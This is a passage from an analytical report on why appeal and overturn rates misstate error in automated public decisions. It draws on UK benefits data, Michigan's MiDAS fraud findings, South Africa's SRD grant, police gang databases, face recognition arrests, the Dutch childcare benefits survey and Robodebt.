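In the invented agency, 1,000 of 10,000 people appealed and 600 won. Suppose every overturned decision was wrong and every upheld decision was right. We still don't know how many of the 9,000 decisions that weren't appealed were wrong. The agency's error rate could be anywhere from 6% (600 of 10,000), if all 9,000 were right, to 96% (9,600 of 10,000), if all 9,000 were wrong.

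The general formula is:

Share of all decisions that were wrong = u × w + (1 − u) × e

As before, u is the share of people who appeal and w is the share of appellants who win. The new term, e, is the share of unappealed decisions that were wrong. With u at 0.1 and w at 0.6:

| Wrong decisions among the 9,000 (e) | Wrong decisions among all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% |
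| 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 96% |

Applying the 60% overturn rate to everyone means assuming the fourth row. The distance between the extremes is 1 − u, here 90 percentage points, whatever the overturn rate. If appellants had won 90% of their cases instead, the range would have been 9% to 99%, which is just as wide. Only more information about the unappealed decisions can narrow the range.

An agency can get that information by having independent staff check a random sample of unappealed files. If they check 300 and find 45 wrong decisions, e is about 15%, and the share of all decisions that were wrong is 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 19.5%. Allowing for sampling error, the range is roughly 16% to 23%, or about seven points wide, compared with 90 points without the sample.

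The DWP samples claims to estimate fraud and error. According to the National Audit Office, the DWP estimated that errors by the department and other official bodies led to £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2025–26, and that claimants missed out on another £3.7 billion because of their own mistakes. Appeals would reveal only a fraction of this, since many of the people affected presumably never noticed. But the sample measures whether the department paid people the right amount, so it misses anyone who gets nothing because the department wrongly refused their claim.

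The assumption that overturned decisions were wrong and upheld ones right also needs checking. A tribunal may reverse a decision because the claimant brought a medical letter the agency had never seen. Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026) reports that the DWP rescinded almost 200 penalties, citing procedural errors and "insufficient evidence". A penalty can be unlawful for either reason even if the claimant did break the rules. Such a penalty still counts as a wrong decision, but an agency needs to know what kind of error it made to prevent more like it.

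### Good news and bad news in the same figures

Managers like to treat few appeals as a sign of good decisions. The figures they watch most closely all have at least two readings:

| What the records show | Innocent reading | Troubling reading | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people appeal | Most decisions are right and people understand them | Letters went astray, or people saw no point in appealing | Proof of delivery and a check of random unappealed files |
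| Appellants win most cases | People with weak cases drop out, or winners bring new evidence | The agency makes many mistakes and its internal reviews miss them | The reason for each reversal |
| Appeals fall | The agency decides better or corrects errors sooner | A new hurdle discourages people, or free advice has disappeared | The number of adverse decisions and the share of people who reach each step |

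The UK has an example of the last row. In 2013 the government began requiring most benefit claimants to ask the DWP for an internal review, called a mandatory reconsideration, before they could appeal. Appeals to the benefits tribunal fell from about half a million in 2012–13 to just over 110,000 two years later. Some people no longer needed to appeal because the DWP had corrected its decision. Others gave up after the extra step. The DWP was also reassessing fewer people on sickness benefits, which left fewer decisions to dispute. We can't tell from the total number of appeals how much each of these contributed to the fall.

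### UK benefits, from reconsideration to tribunal

The most complete British figures concern Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability. A health professional assesses the claimant and a DWP case manager decides, so the decision is not automated. But the statistics follow the same decisions from one step to the next, which is rare, and they are an example of what an agency could publish about its automated decisions. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) covers decisions made from January 2021 to December 2025, and disputes about them up to March 2026.

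| Step | First decisions on a claim | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Reconsiderations requested | 20% of decisions | 12% of decisions |
| Reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% of those completed | 28% of those completed |
| Appeals lodged after reconsideration | 34% of those completed | 37% of those completed |
| Appeals the DWP conceded before a hearing | 19% of appeals | 45% of appeals |
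| Appeals the claimant won at a hearing | 65% of those heard | 80% of those heard |
| Decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% of all decisions | 1% of all decisions |

Tribunals overturn 65% of the initial decisions they hear, which is 3% of all initial decisions. Neither figure is an error rate, though the first makes the DWP look careless and the second makes it look reliable.

The 3% also has too large a denominator for studying harm, because it counts all 3.6 million decisions, and 54% of those granted PIP. About 1.7 million people were refused. If they had made all 710,000 requests for reconsideration, 43% of them would have disputed the decision, about twice the 20% in the table. The true share is lower because some people who got an award asked for a higher one. An agency has to count adverse decisions separately to learn what share of harmed people complain.

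Many people stop after the reconsideration. For every 100 completed reconsiderations of first decisions, 84 left the award unchanged and 34 led to an appeal. So at least 50 left the original decision in place and were not appealed, though a few recent ones may still reach the tribunal. Nobody knows how many of those 50 would have won, and the 65% success rate of people who appealed is a poor guide because they may have had stronger cases or better help.

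The overturn rate also leaves out appeals that the DWP conceded. Of 100 appeals against award reviews, the department conceded 45. If a tribunal had heard the other 55 and claimants had won 80% of them, another 44 would have succeeded, for a total of 89. That is an upper estimate, since claimants withdraw some appeals. A department that concedes its weakest cases early will lower its overturn rate at hearings. Claimants whose appeals were conceded got their money sooner but were not heard in person, so they may have felt quite differently than they would have after a hearing.

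Changes in appeal figures are hard to interpret, as the latest tribunal data show. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) counts 46,000 new social security and child support appeals in April to June 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Claimants won 60% of the 20,000 cases that went to a hearing, the same share as the year before. They won 67% of PIP hearings and 45% of hearings about Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The tribunal had 129,000 open cases, and those it closed had taken 37 weeks on average.

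The rise may be partly due to the DWP working through its backlog. Since October 2025 it has completed more PIP reconsiderations than it has received, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), and people can appeal only after their reconsideration is complete. The DWP completed 91,000 in the quarter to April 2026, 42% more than a year before, while new requests rose by only 10%. But the share of new PIP claims that succeeded also fell, from 43% to 37%, so more people had a refusal to dispute. We can't tell from the stable overturn rate whether those extra refusals were right.

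Many people cannot appeal yet because they are still waiting for a reconsideration. In October 2026, 88,500 Universal Credit reconsiderations and 71,000 for PIP were outstanding, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Universal Credit is more automated than PIP because software calculates each month's payment from earnings that employers report to the tax authority. However, the tribunal figures are broken down by benefit, not by the cause of the dispute, so a claimant who thinks the software used the wrong month's wages is counted with one who disagrees with a medical assessment.

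### Records for a model that selects claims

The DWP is testing a model that would choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, in which staff check whether people still qualify and receive the right amount. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department says staff will make all the decisions. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) records that staff found 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25 to be incorrect. Staff found nothing wrong with the other 80%, so those claimants had no decision to appeal against, however stressful they found the review.

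A review can do serious harm even when it clears someone. *Risky business* (Stevens) describes an earlier exercise in which the DWP suspended people's benefits for months after flagging them as a high fraud risk. If a claimant's money is later restored, the suspension may never appear in appeal statistics. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first study of its kind, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a Targeted Case Review. Interviews like these can find problems that the department doesn't log, but 22 interviews can't show how common those problems are.

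In October 2026 a UK Member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, what share of the referrals were upheld, and how both varied between groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. In the published reply, a minister gave no numbers and said that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That description arguably excludes a model that selects claims for an accuracy check, since an official would decide whether to suspect fraud, even though the claimant is checked because the model selected the claim.

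An earlier DWP model was used to detect fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. The DWP told a parliamentary committee that over three years the model had identified around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then rejected. To find out whether those rejections were right, the department would have to track how many of these people later proved their claims, and check a sample of those who didn't try.

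For the new model, the most important record is the reason for each review. The DWP should store the score, the version of the model and the cut-off, and should also select some claims for review at random. If reviewers find errors in 300 of 1,000 claims that the model selected and in 150 of 1,000 random ones, the model finds errors at twice the rate of random selection. Without the random group, nobody can tell whether the model is useful or whether a group it often selects really makes more mistakes. Reviewers should not know which claims are random, because they may look harder at a claim with a high score.

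The department would also need to record when it first contacted the claimant, whether it suspended payments, what the reviewer decided, and any later reconsideration or appeal. CPAG, a charity that campaigns against child poverty, noted in *DWP's targeted case review* that the DWP did not record how long it took to contact people under review. When a review clears someone, the file should show how long the review lasted and what the person had to provide.

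### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's experience shows what an agency can discover by checking decisions whether or not anyone appealed them. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared benefit claims with employers' wage records to find discrepancies. The software sent a questionnaire to anyone with a discrepancy and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not answer within ten days or gave certain answers. It then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, in many cases without any official looking at the file.

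The MiDAS process could fail at nearly every step before an appeal. The agency posted many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. Some people did not learn that they had been found guilty until the state seized their tax refunds, long after the 30-day deadline to appeal. Judging MiDAS by its appeals would have left these people out.

After lawsuits and press reports, the agency went back over its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It announced the results in 2017:

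| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

This comes close to directly measuring the error rate in both appealed and unappealed cases. However, the agency was judging its own work, and it judged whether there had been fraud, so some of the 44,100 may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. The lower rate for cases with human involvement does not prove that officials prevented errors, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. Even so, human involvement did not guarantee accuracy, since officials took part in almost 10,000 wrong accusations.

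Michigan's review of so many old decisions was unusual, but the UK has done something similar. After a 2019 Supreme Court ruling changed how the UK assesses PIP, the DWP applied the ruling to existing claims. DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026) gives the final results. Such reviews can reach people who never complained. They also change what a researcher can ask, because some people learn only from the review that an agency wronged them years ago.

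### South Africa's relief grant

In South Africa, almost all appeals over the Social Relief of Distress grant failed. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for people with no other support, and it now pays R370 a month, about US$23. Software decides who qualifies by checking applicants' bank accounts and government databases. According to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), one test was whether someone had received any bank deposit, which could have been a loan or money held for somebody else. From 2022 people could apply only online, and appeals were online too. The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million.

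The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. In January 2025 the High Court ruled that parts of the rules were unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the challengers told the appeal court in August 2026 that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time, while 99% of applicants' appeals failed. They called these figures a "massive red flag".

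An agency could present a 1% overturn rate as proof that it is nearly always right even if many of its refusals were wrong. If a third of refusals were wrong and the people who appealed were typical, a sound appeal process would overturn about 33 of every 100 appeals, so a process that overturned only one would miss about 32 errors. That can happen if an appeal repeats the original check against the same data, because a loan that counted as income the first time will count again. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that without human review the grant system cannot account for how people with informal work get by.

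The two percentages come from one side in a lawsuit and may not have the same denominator, so the figure of 32 is only an illustration. The number of appeals also differs from the number of people who appeal, because the grant agency checks people again each month and they appeal against each month's refusal separately. One determined applicant could lose six appeals while someone without a phone makes none. Damons's *South Africa* (2026) reports that a judge at the hearing asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The court had still not given judgment on 25 November 2026, according to Damons's *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026).

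### Police lists that people don't know they are on

A welfare claimant at least notices that the money has stopped, but someone whom the police have marked as a gang member may notice only that officers stop him more often. If no one tells him about the label, he can't recognize that it has harmed him or appeal it, so appeal records leave him out.

CalGang is a gang database shared by police forces across California. Officers add people who meet criteria such as admitting gang membership, so the software stores and spreads officers' judgments. In 2016 the California State Auditor examined the records of 100 people from four forces and found that the forces could not justify including 13 of them. It also found 42 people who were recorded as being under one year old when they were added, 28 of them supposedly because they had admitted to being gang members.

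State law already required police forces to notify minors and their parents before adding a minor to the database. The auditor checked 129 juvenile records and found that forces had not given proper notice for more than 70% of them. The number of removal requests from these families would therefore have reflected the lack of proper notice as much as their opinion of the database.

California has since extended notice to most adults and created a clearer process for removal. A person can ask the force to remove the entry, and if it refuses, ask a court. The court must order removal unless the force proves active membership by clear and convincing evidence. If the force doesn't reply within 30 days, the request counts as refused. The state also has to publish how many people ask for removal and how many succeed. Interpreting those figures requires knowing how many refusals were decisions and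 how many were failures to reply, and how the number of requests compares with the number of notices people received.

An outside investigation may matter more than individual requests. In 2020, after allegations that Los Angeles officers had falsified entries in CalGang, the state's attorney general barred all police forces from using the Los Angeles department's records, which made up about a quarter of the database. The decision applied to everyone in those records, including people who had never heard of CalGang.

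The lack of appeals against Chicago's police gang database does not show whether people accepted being listed in it. The city's inspector general found in 2019 that police had labelled more than 134,000 people as gang members over two decades without notifying them or giving them a way to contest the label. Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez learned that he was listed after immigration agents raided his home in 2017. Police had recorded him as a member of rival gangs, and they admitted the mistake after he sued. In 2023 a civilian oversight commission voted to scrap the database.

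Risk lists go further than gang databases by using software to score people. From 2013 to 2019, Chicago police also used the Strategic Subject List, which estimated how likely someone was to be involved in a shooting, as a victim or an offender. Some people learned they were on it when officers came to their door to warn them. These visits gave them no information they could check and no form for contesting their listing.

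Most successful challenges to such lists have been lawsuits, and they often changed more than the challenger's entry. London's Gangs Matrix gave each person on it a score for the harm they might do. Awate Suleiman, a musician, spent years trying to find out whether he was on it before he joined a legal challenge. In a 2022 settlement, the Metropolitan Police accepted that the Matrix had operated unlawfully and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people. It abandoned the Matrix in 2024. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office scored people on their criminal histories and sent deputies to visit them and their families repeatedly. Four residents sued, and in 2024 the office admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights. An overturn rate calculated from these two cases would be 100%, but it would be uninformative because only unusually persistent people with lawyers got that far.

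### Arrests after a face recognition match

Face recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns a list of similar faces. An officer picks a candidate and often asks a witness to identify that person from a set of photographs. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after the software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image of a shoplifter. He was the first American publicly known to have been wrongly arrested in this way. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and learned what had happened because detectives showed him the pictures and he could see that the shoplifter was not him.

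By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had identified at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges in every case. These are only the cases that came to light, so dividing eight by the number of searches wouldn't give an error rate. The newspaper also found that police seldom told suspects they had used the technology. A man cleared by an alibi may therefore believe that a witness made a mistake, and never know there was a match to complain about.

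People cannot appeal a face recognition match itself. If the charges are dropped or the person sues, the file will record a dismissal or a settlement, not an overturned search. Some people with a weak alibi may have pleaded guilty, which would make a false match look like a success. Williams sued, and in 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based on a match alone. It also agreed to audit the cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. Like the review in Michigan, such an audit can find people who would not have been identified through complaints.

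### What an agency should log

Most of the gaps described here would be much smaller if agencies kept a record of every decision from the day they made it, instead of opening a file when somebody appeals. Each person needs the same identifier at every step, because separate totals for reviews and appeals don't show who dropped out. Independent researchers should get the data without names, but the agency needs to keep contact details, with proper safeguards, so that people who never appealed can be surveyed later.

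| Step | Fields to log for each decision |
|---|---|
| Decision | Date; what the person lost; the data and rule the agency used; model version, score and cut-off; whether selection was random; what the official changed and how long it took |
| Notice | Date, language and channel; whether the letter arrived; whether it mentioned software and the right to appeal; the legal reason for any decision to withhold notice |
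| Recognising an error | Calls and messages about the decision; requests for the file or an explanation; what the agency answered |
| Internal review | Dates of request and reply; new evidence; whether the reviewer was independent of the first decision; result |
| Independent appeal | Date; representation; whether the person withdrew or missed a deadline; whether the agency conceded; date of any hearing |
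| Result | Upheld, partly changed or overturned; the reason, such as false data, an unlawful rule or new evidence |
| Repair | Date and amount of payment; correction of the file and of copies held elsewhere; whether the agency checked similar decisions |
| End of the dispute | Whether the person agreed, gave up, ran out of time or never replied, with "unknown" as a permitted answer |

Police forces should also record every officer and outside body that saw a person's flag, and every stop, visit or arrest that followed it. If a face recognition search led to an arrest, the file should include the search image, the full list of candidates and the evidence police had before the match. Each year, welfare agencies and police forces should have a random sample of undisputed cases independently checked, and store each result with the original decision.

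## What surveys of harmed people found after compensation and apology

Even a complete log of decisions would not record what people believe, so researchers have to ask them. In 2021 the Dutch government surveyed parents who had registered as possible victims of its childcare benefits scandal. Tens of thousands had registered, ministers had apologised in public, and the government had begun to pay €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. The parents' answers are some of the best evidence on how people who suffered real losses regard redress, but they cannot establish whether the payment worked.

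### What the risk model did and what the repayment rules did

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and corrected the amount later. From 2013 it used a model trained on past claims to score applications for the risk of error. Officials checked the highest-scoring files by hand, without knowing why the model had scored them highly. Until 2018 the model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so two otherwise identical applications could get different scores.

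The model influenced which parents officials checked, but how much those parents lost depended on the rules. If a parent could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. A mother who had received €10,000 and fallen €300 short on her own share could owe the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also refused reasonable payment plans to parents they labelled dishonest or grossly negligent. A fraud team stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents because it suspected the childcare agency they used.

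Many victims had never been selected by the model. In the 2021 survey, 35% of parents dated their first repayment demand to before 2010, at least three years before the model existed. The published results do not separate the parents whom the model selected from the others. The survey is evidence about a harsh system in which software played a part, and we can't use it to determine whether people forgive an algorithm more or less readily than an official.

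### What parents said in 2021

The government's recovery agency, which assesses victims and pays them, commissioned the survey from the research firm Motivaction. The agency drew 10,000 parents at random from the roughly 40,000 who had registered (van der Grient and Kay, 2021, *Behoeftenonderzoek onder mogelijk gedupeerden van de kinderopvangtoeslag*). Its own staff telephoned them, and parents could also answer online. Between 31 August and 27 October 2021, 1,085 parents took part.

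| What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust in government | 64% little, very little or none; 20% average; 12% great or very great |
| Whether the €30,000 had arrived | 47% yes |
| Experience of the recovery process | 4.8 out of 10 |
| "I dare to claim benefits again in future" | 53% scored it 1 to 5; 23% scored it 8 to 10 |
| "I would like to be able to trust the government more again" | 59% scored it 8 to 10; 15% scored it 1 to 5 |
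| Main need in order to cope | 40% quick money; 42% explanation and apology; 18% didn't know or wouldn't say |

Six in ten parents still had serious problems in at least one area of life, such as money, housing or family, and 61% often or always felt stressed. By their own estimates, the authority had demanded about €27,000 back on average. For a typical parent, the €30,000 would have covered the demand but left little to make up for a lost job or home.

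Two of the figures need some care. The 4.8 is not a grade that parents gave the process. Van der Grient and Kay calculated it from parents' agreement with ten statements, which they grouped into seven topics and then averaged. One topic is partly about whether parents wanted contact at all (6.5), and another is about whether they could or would do more themselves (5.5). Neither is clearly a judgment of the agency. The other five topics are contact frequency, clarity, speed, personal treatment and thoroughness, and their average is lower:

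(3.0 + 4.7 + 4.4 + 4.9 + 4.5) ÷ 5 = 4.3

The 53% who feared claiming again are the parents who gave a low score to a statement about daring to do so. Van der Grient and Kay give the base for this group of questions as 624 parents, not 1,085. The 53% includes 9% who chose 5, close to the middle of the scale, but 31% chose 1, the most fearful answer available. If these parents don't claim benefits they qualify for, they will be missing from the agency's later customer surveys.

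The survey asked about trust, so the answers are not direct evidence of legitimacy. But most registered parents still distrusted the government, whatever had caused any change in their views since the scandal, so the payments had not yet put things right for most of them.

### Why the survey can't show whether the payment worked

It is tempting to put the 64% with little or no trust beside the 47% who had received €30,000 and conclude that money doesn't restore trust. But both are shares of all the parents, including those who had received nothing. If the two groups overlapped as little as possible, 11% of parents had both received the money and distrusted the government:

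64% + 47% − 100% = 11%

That would be 23% of those who had received the money (11 ÷ 47). If the groups overlapped as much as possible, every parent who had received it still distrusted the government. The two headline figures are consistent with any share from 23% to 100%.

Nobody had measured the same parents' trust before the payment, so the 64% could reflect a recovery or a further decline. The question also asked how much trust parents had left after their problems with childcare benefit, and this reminder of the scandal may have lowered the trust they reported.

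A comparison within the survey looks more promising. Van der Grient and Kay report results separately for 567 recognised victims, who had heard that they qualified for the €30,000, and for the other 518 parents. The recognised victims rated their experience of the recovery process 5.0, compared with 4.5 for the others, and were more likely to think that the staff meant well (5.9 against 4.9).

This gap of half a point is not the effect of the payment. About one in nine recognised victims had not yet received the money. The other group was a mixture of parents who were still waiting and parents whom the agency had turned down, and people who have just heard that they will get nothing tend to think poorly of the process. Suppose that the payment had no effect at all, that recognised and waiting parents both rated the process 5.0, and that rejected parents rated it 2.5. If a fifth of the mixed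 group had been rejected, its average would be:

0.8 × 5.0 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 4.5

This invented example reproduces the published gap exactly. The groups may also have differed from the start. For instance, the agency may have recognised parents sooner if their cases were simple or if they were better at dealing with officials. Van der Grient and Kay note that the few parents who still trusted the government were those the scandal had hit least. To isolate the effect of payment, a study would have to account for all these differences, including the severity of the harm.

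In 2021, 89% of the recognised victims had not yet heard the result of the full assessment that would determine their compensation. Most parents were therefore judging a process that had barely started for them, and even a perfect comparison would have tested only a first instalment.

### Who was missing from the answers

With 1,085 answers, the 64% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The parents who did not answer are a larger source of uncertainty. Of the 10,000 parents sampled, 11% took part, and van der Grient and Kay give no response rate, so it is unclear how many refused and how many the staff never reached.

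Parents who had not registered could not be sampled. Some of them presumably didn't know about the scheme, had moved abroad or wanted nothing more to do with the government. The list also included people who had registered but whom the agency later found not to be victims, so for both reasons it did not represent the harmed population.

The callers worked for the agency deciding the parents' cases. Parents waiting for money had a reason to be polite, and those afraid of the tax authority may not have answered the phone. Both would make the results look better than they should. But angry parents may have welcomed the chance to complain, so the overall direction of the bias is uncertain.

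Van der Grient and Kay weighted the answers by the year of the first repayment demand. They found that the sample matched the agency's records reasonably well on the amounts reclaimed, though parents with demands of €80,000 or more seemed underrepresented. Weighting by year cannot correct for distrust among people who refused to talk, because nobody knows how common that distrust was.

A smaller survey from the same year shows how extreme the selection can be. Raad voor Rechtsbijstand's *Uitkomsten eerste enquêtes over de herstelregelingen kinderopvangtoeslag* gives the Dutch Legal Aid Board's results from 127 parents who were using its free lawyers. Of these, 78% had found the board easy to contact. But parents had to contact the board before they could be surveyed, so the survey left out anyone who had found that impossible. The 127 were also only about a fifth of the parents who had agreed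 to take part in research.

### Money, explanation and apology

Parents were split almost evenly between quick money (40%) and explanation and apology (42%), but the split followed a pattern. Van der Grient and Kay grouped parents by how many problems they still had, and by how strongly they wanted to trust the government again and to do more in the process. They called parents who scored high on both wishes "future-oriented".

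| Remaining problems | Future-oriented | Share of parents | Mainly quick money | Mainly explanation and apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | More | 39% | 33% | 54% |
| Fewer | Less | 21% | 35% | 40% |
| More | More | 24% | 56% | 33% |
| More | Less | 15% | 41% | 28% |

Parents with more problems chose money more often, and those whose lives had settled tended to choose explanation and apology. This makes sense because an apology doesn't cover living costs. A government that used the overall 42% to justify putting explanation and apology before money would fail the parents in the most trouble. However, parents had to choose between things that many of them wanted together, and they were asked what they needed rather than what had helped them.

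Explanation and apology were a single answer, so we can't tell from the split which of them parents wanted. When asked about them separately, parents gave almost the same average scores, with 7.1 out of 10 for wanting a personal apology and 7.3 for wanting to know exactly what had gone wrong in their case. Wanting to understand why they in particular had run into problems also scored 7.3. For a parent whom the risk model had selected, a full answer to that question would have to include her score and the factors behind it, which the officials who checked her file hadn't known.

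The interviews and group sessions in Livework Studio's *Ouderbeleving herstelproces kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire* (2021) help explain these scores. The design firm conducted this companion study to find faults in the process and recruited parents mainly through a parents' organisation and municipalities, so the findings don't show how common each view was. Some parents valued an apology and others thought it pointless, depending largely on whether they believed the intention behind it. Parents wanted the government to admit its mistakes, to accept that it could never fully put them right, and to do everything it could to help now.

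The compensation payments had a similar problem. Some parents didn't dare to spend the €30,000, and others withdrew it in cash as soon as it arrived, because they feared the tax authority would take it back. The government would record the payment as complete in both cases. Repeated assurances that the money was theirs did not help, because they came from the government that had reclaimed money from them before.

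Parents also hoped that the amount itself would show that the government recognised what it had done. The method of calculation made this harder. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen periode mei* (2025), a progress report to parliament, victims get compensation for the money wrongly reclaimed, another 25% of that amount for material damage, and €500 for each half-year that the problems lasted. Suppose the authority wrongly took €20,000 from a mother whose problems lasted eight years. Leaving aside any other items, she would get:

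€20,000 + (0.25 × €20,000) + (16 × €500) = €33,000

The agency would call all €33,000 compensation, even though €20,000 of it was the parent's own money. Parents told Livework Studio that this use of the word bothered them. This may be one reason 67% of parents in the Motivaction survey wanted to understand exactly how the agency calculated their amount, while only 26% said they just wanted enough money.

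Gestures made too early can also do harm. MWM2's *Denk mee maatschappelijk herstel* (2024) reports on eight meetings in which a research firm brought together harmed parents, other citizens and officials to discuss repairing the damage to society. The parents wanted the government to finish their cases first. Some participants thought that commemorating the scandal while payments were late would be an attempt to cover up the delays. But the meetings went well, and one parent said that something changes when you can look people in the eye. This fits the idea that people value a hearing as a sign of respect, although the parents who agreed to meet officials were probably not the most distrustful.

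These studies don't separate the effects of money, explanation and apology. Most parents received them together or were still waiting for some of them, and the studies recorded what parents wanted or how they felt. The evidence does suggest that a failure in one can undermine the others, since an apology loses its value if the money is late, and the money is less reassuring if nobody explains whether it is safe to spend.

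### The recovery scheme up to late 2026

The basic compensation eventually reached most of those who had registered and qualified. The Ministerie van Financiën reported that by August 2025, 97% of registered parents had the result of their full assessment, and the average award to victims was about €40,400. Families who had used every part of the scheme except compensation for additional damage had received money and support worth about €117,500 on average. But only 2,624 parents had received compensation for additional damage, such as a lost career or a forced house sale.

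Parents can now claim for additional damage in two ways. They can tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien of the Netherlands, which works out an amount. Or they can list the damage themselves through MijnHerstel, a government website that opened in December 2025. Both routes use the same principles. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the website can produce an offer within a month and that SGH takes three times as long. Even so, four in five parents choose SGH.

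Unlike a survey answer, this choice has real consequences for the parents. They seem willing to wait so that they can tell their story or avoid dealing with the government directly. They may also expect a higher offer, follow a lawyer's advice or dislike online forms, and the figures don't show which of these reasons apply. The ministry had hoped more parents would use the faster website.

The popularity of SGH has added to the delays. In September 2026 it was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675 a month for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. A member of parliament cited a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH started on their claims (Moinat, 2026, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*). In October, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*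 (2026) reported that the government would probably miss its target and that some parents were demanding penalty payments for late decisions. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) describes a bill sent to parliament that month that would clarify the steps and deadlines for municipal support.

Closed cases are a poor measure of acceptance here too. In a written answer, the responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, said that a large share of parents ended their financial recovery after the full assessment (Ergin and Palmen (2025), in *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*). Some were no doubt satisfied, but others may have had further damage and no energy to prove it. Parents who do claim for additional damage normally finish by signing a settlement, but they may sign because they think the offer is fair or because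 they are tired of waiting. Conversely, Livework Studio found in 2021 that some parents used every available objection and appeal because they didn't trust any result the agency gave them.

The most critical evidence from these later years comes from *In gesprek over herstel*, a 2024 report by the government's own inspectorate for taxes, benefits and customs (Inspectie belastingen, toeslagen en douane). Inspectors spoke with more than 100 people in ten group discussions and 44 interviews. Participants had dealt with one of three recovery schemes, which covered childcare benefits, a tax authority blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and a wealth tax. Across all three, they found sincere recognition and justice lacking. They objected to having to prove their losses and to rules that excluded people on formal grounds, such as not having complained in time.

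The inspectors mostly chose people whose losses the government had not fully repaired, and they acknowledge that these people do not represent all victims. Their findings therefore help explain why people were dissatisfied, but do not show how many were. The inspectors concluded that the government had designed the schemes around what it could carry out, using a large-scale, fragmented and automated process. This process, which had some of the same faults as the original system, could work for people with small financial losses, but not for those who had lost their trust along with their home or health.

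Meanwhile, ordinary benefit recipients were becoming more satisfied. In DESAN Research Solutions' *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs 2025* (2025), 873 recipients gave the benefits agency an average of 6.93 out of 10, up from 6.05 in 2023. Their trust in it averaged 3.6 out of 5. Panteia's *Hoe burgers toeslagen ervaren* (2026) likewise describes recipients' trust as stable and slightly above neutral from 2021 to 2024, though some people were afraid to spend their benefits in case they had to pay them back.

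These figures can't be compared directly with the 64% from 2021, which measured trust in the government as a whole. They also provide little information about the victims, who are a small minority of all recipients. People who have stopped claiming out of fear are no longer recipients, so their departure could even raise the agency's ratings.

Redress can also lose legitimacy with the wider public. At a parliamentary committee meeting in March 2026, one member called the scheme a "compensation scandal" and complained of excessive payments, while others complained that victims were still waiting (Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026)). SGH also disputed the government's figure of 3,300 completed claims for additional damage. Taxpayers and victims could easily give opposite answers if surveyed about the same payments.

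### Robodebt: large refunds and few surveys

The software's error is easier to see in Australia's Robodebt scheme, but there is much less evidence about what its victims thought afterwards. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The system would then treat the benefits as overpaid, and the claimant had to prove otherwise.

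The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised refunds, and the next month Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised in parliament for any hurt or harm. Under the scheme, the government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million from 381,000 of them. In a class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021, the government also agreed, without admitting liability, to pay A$112 million, or about A$280 each before costs if split equally among some 400,000 people.

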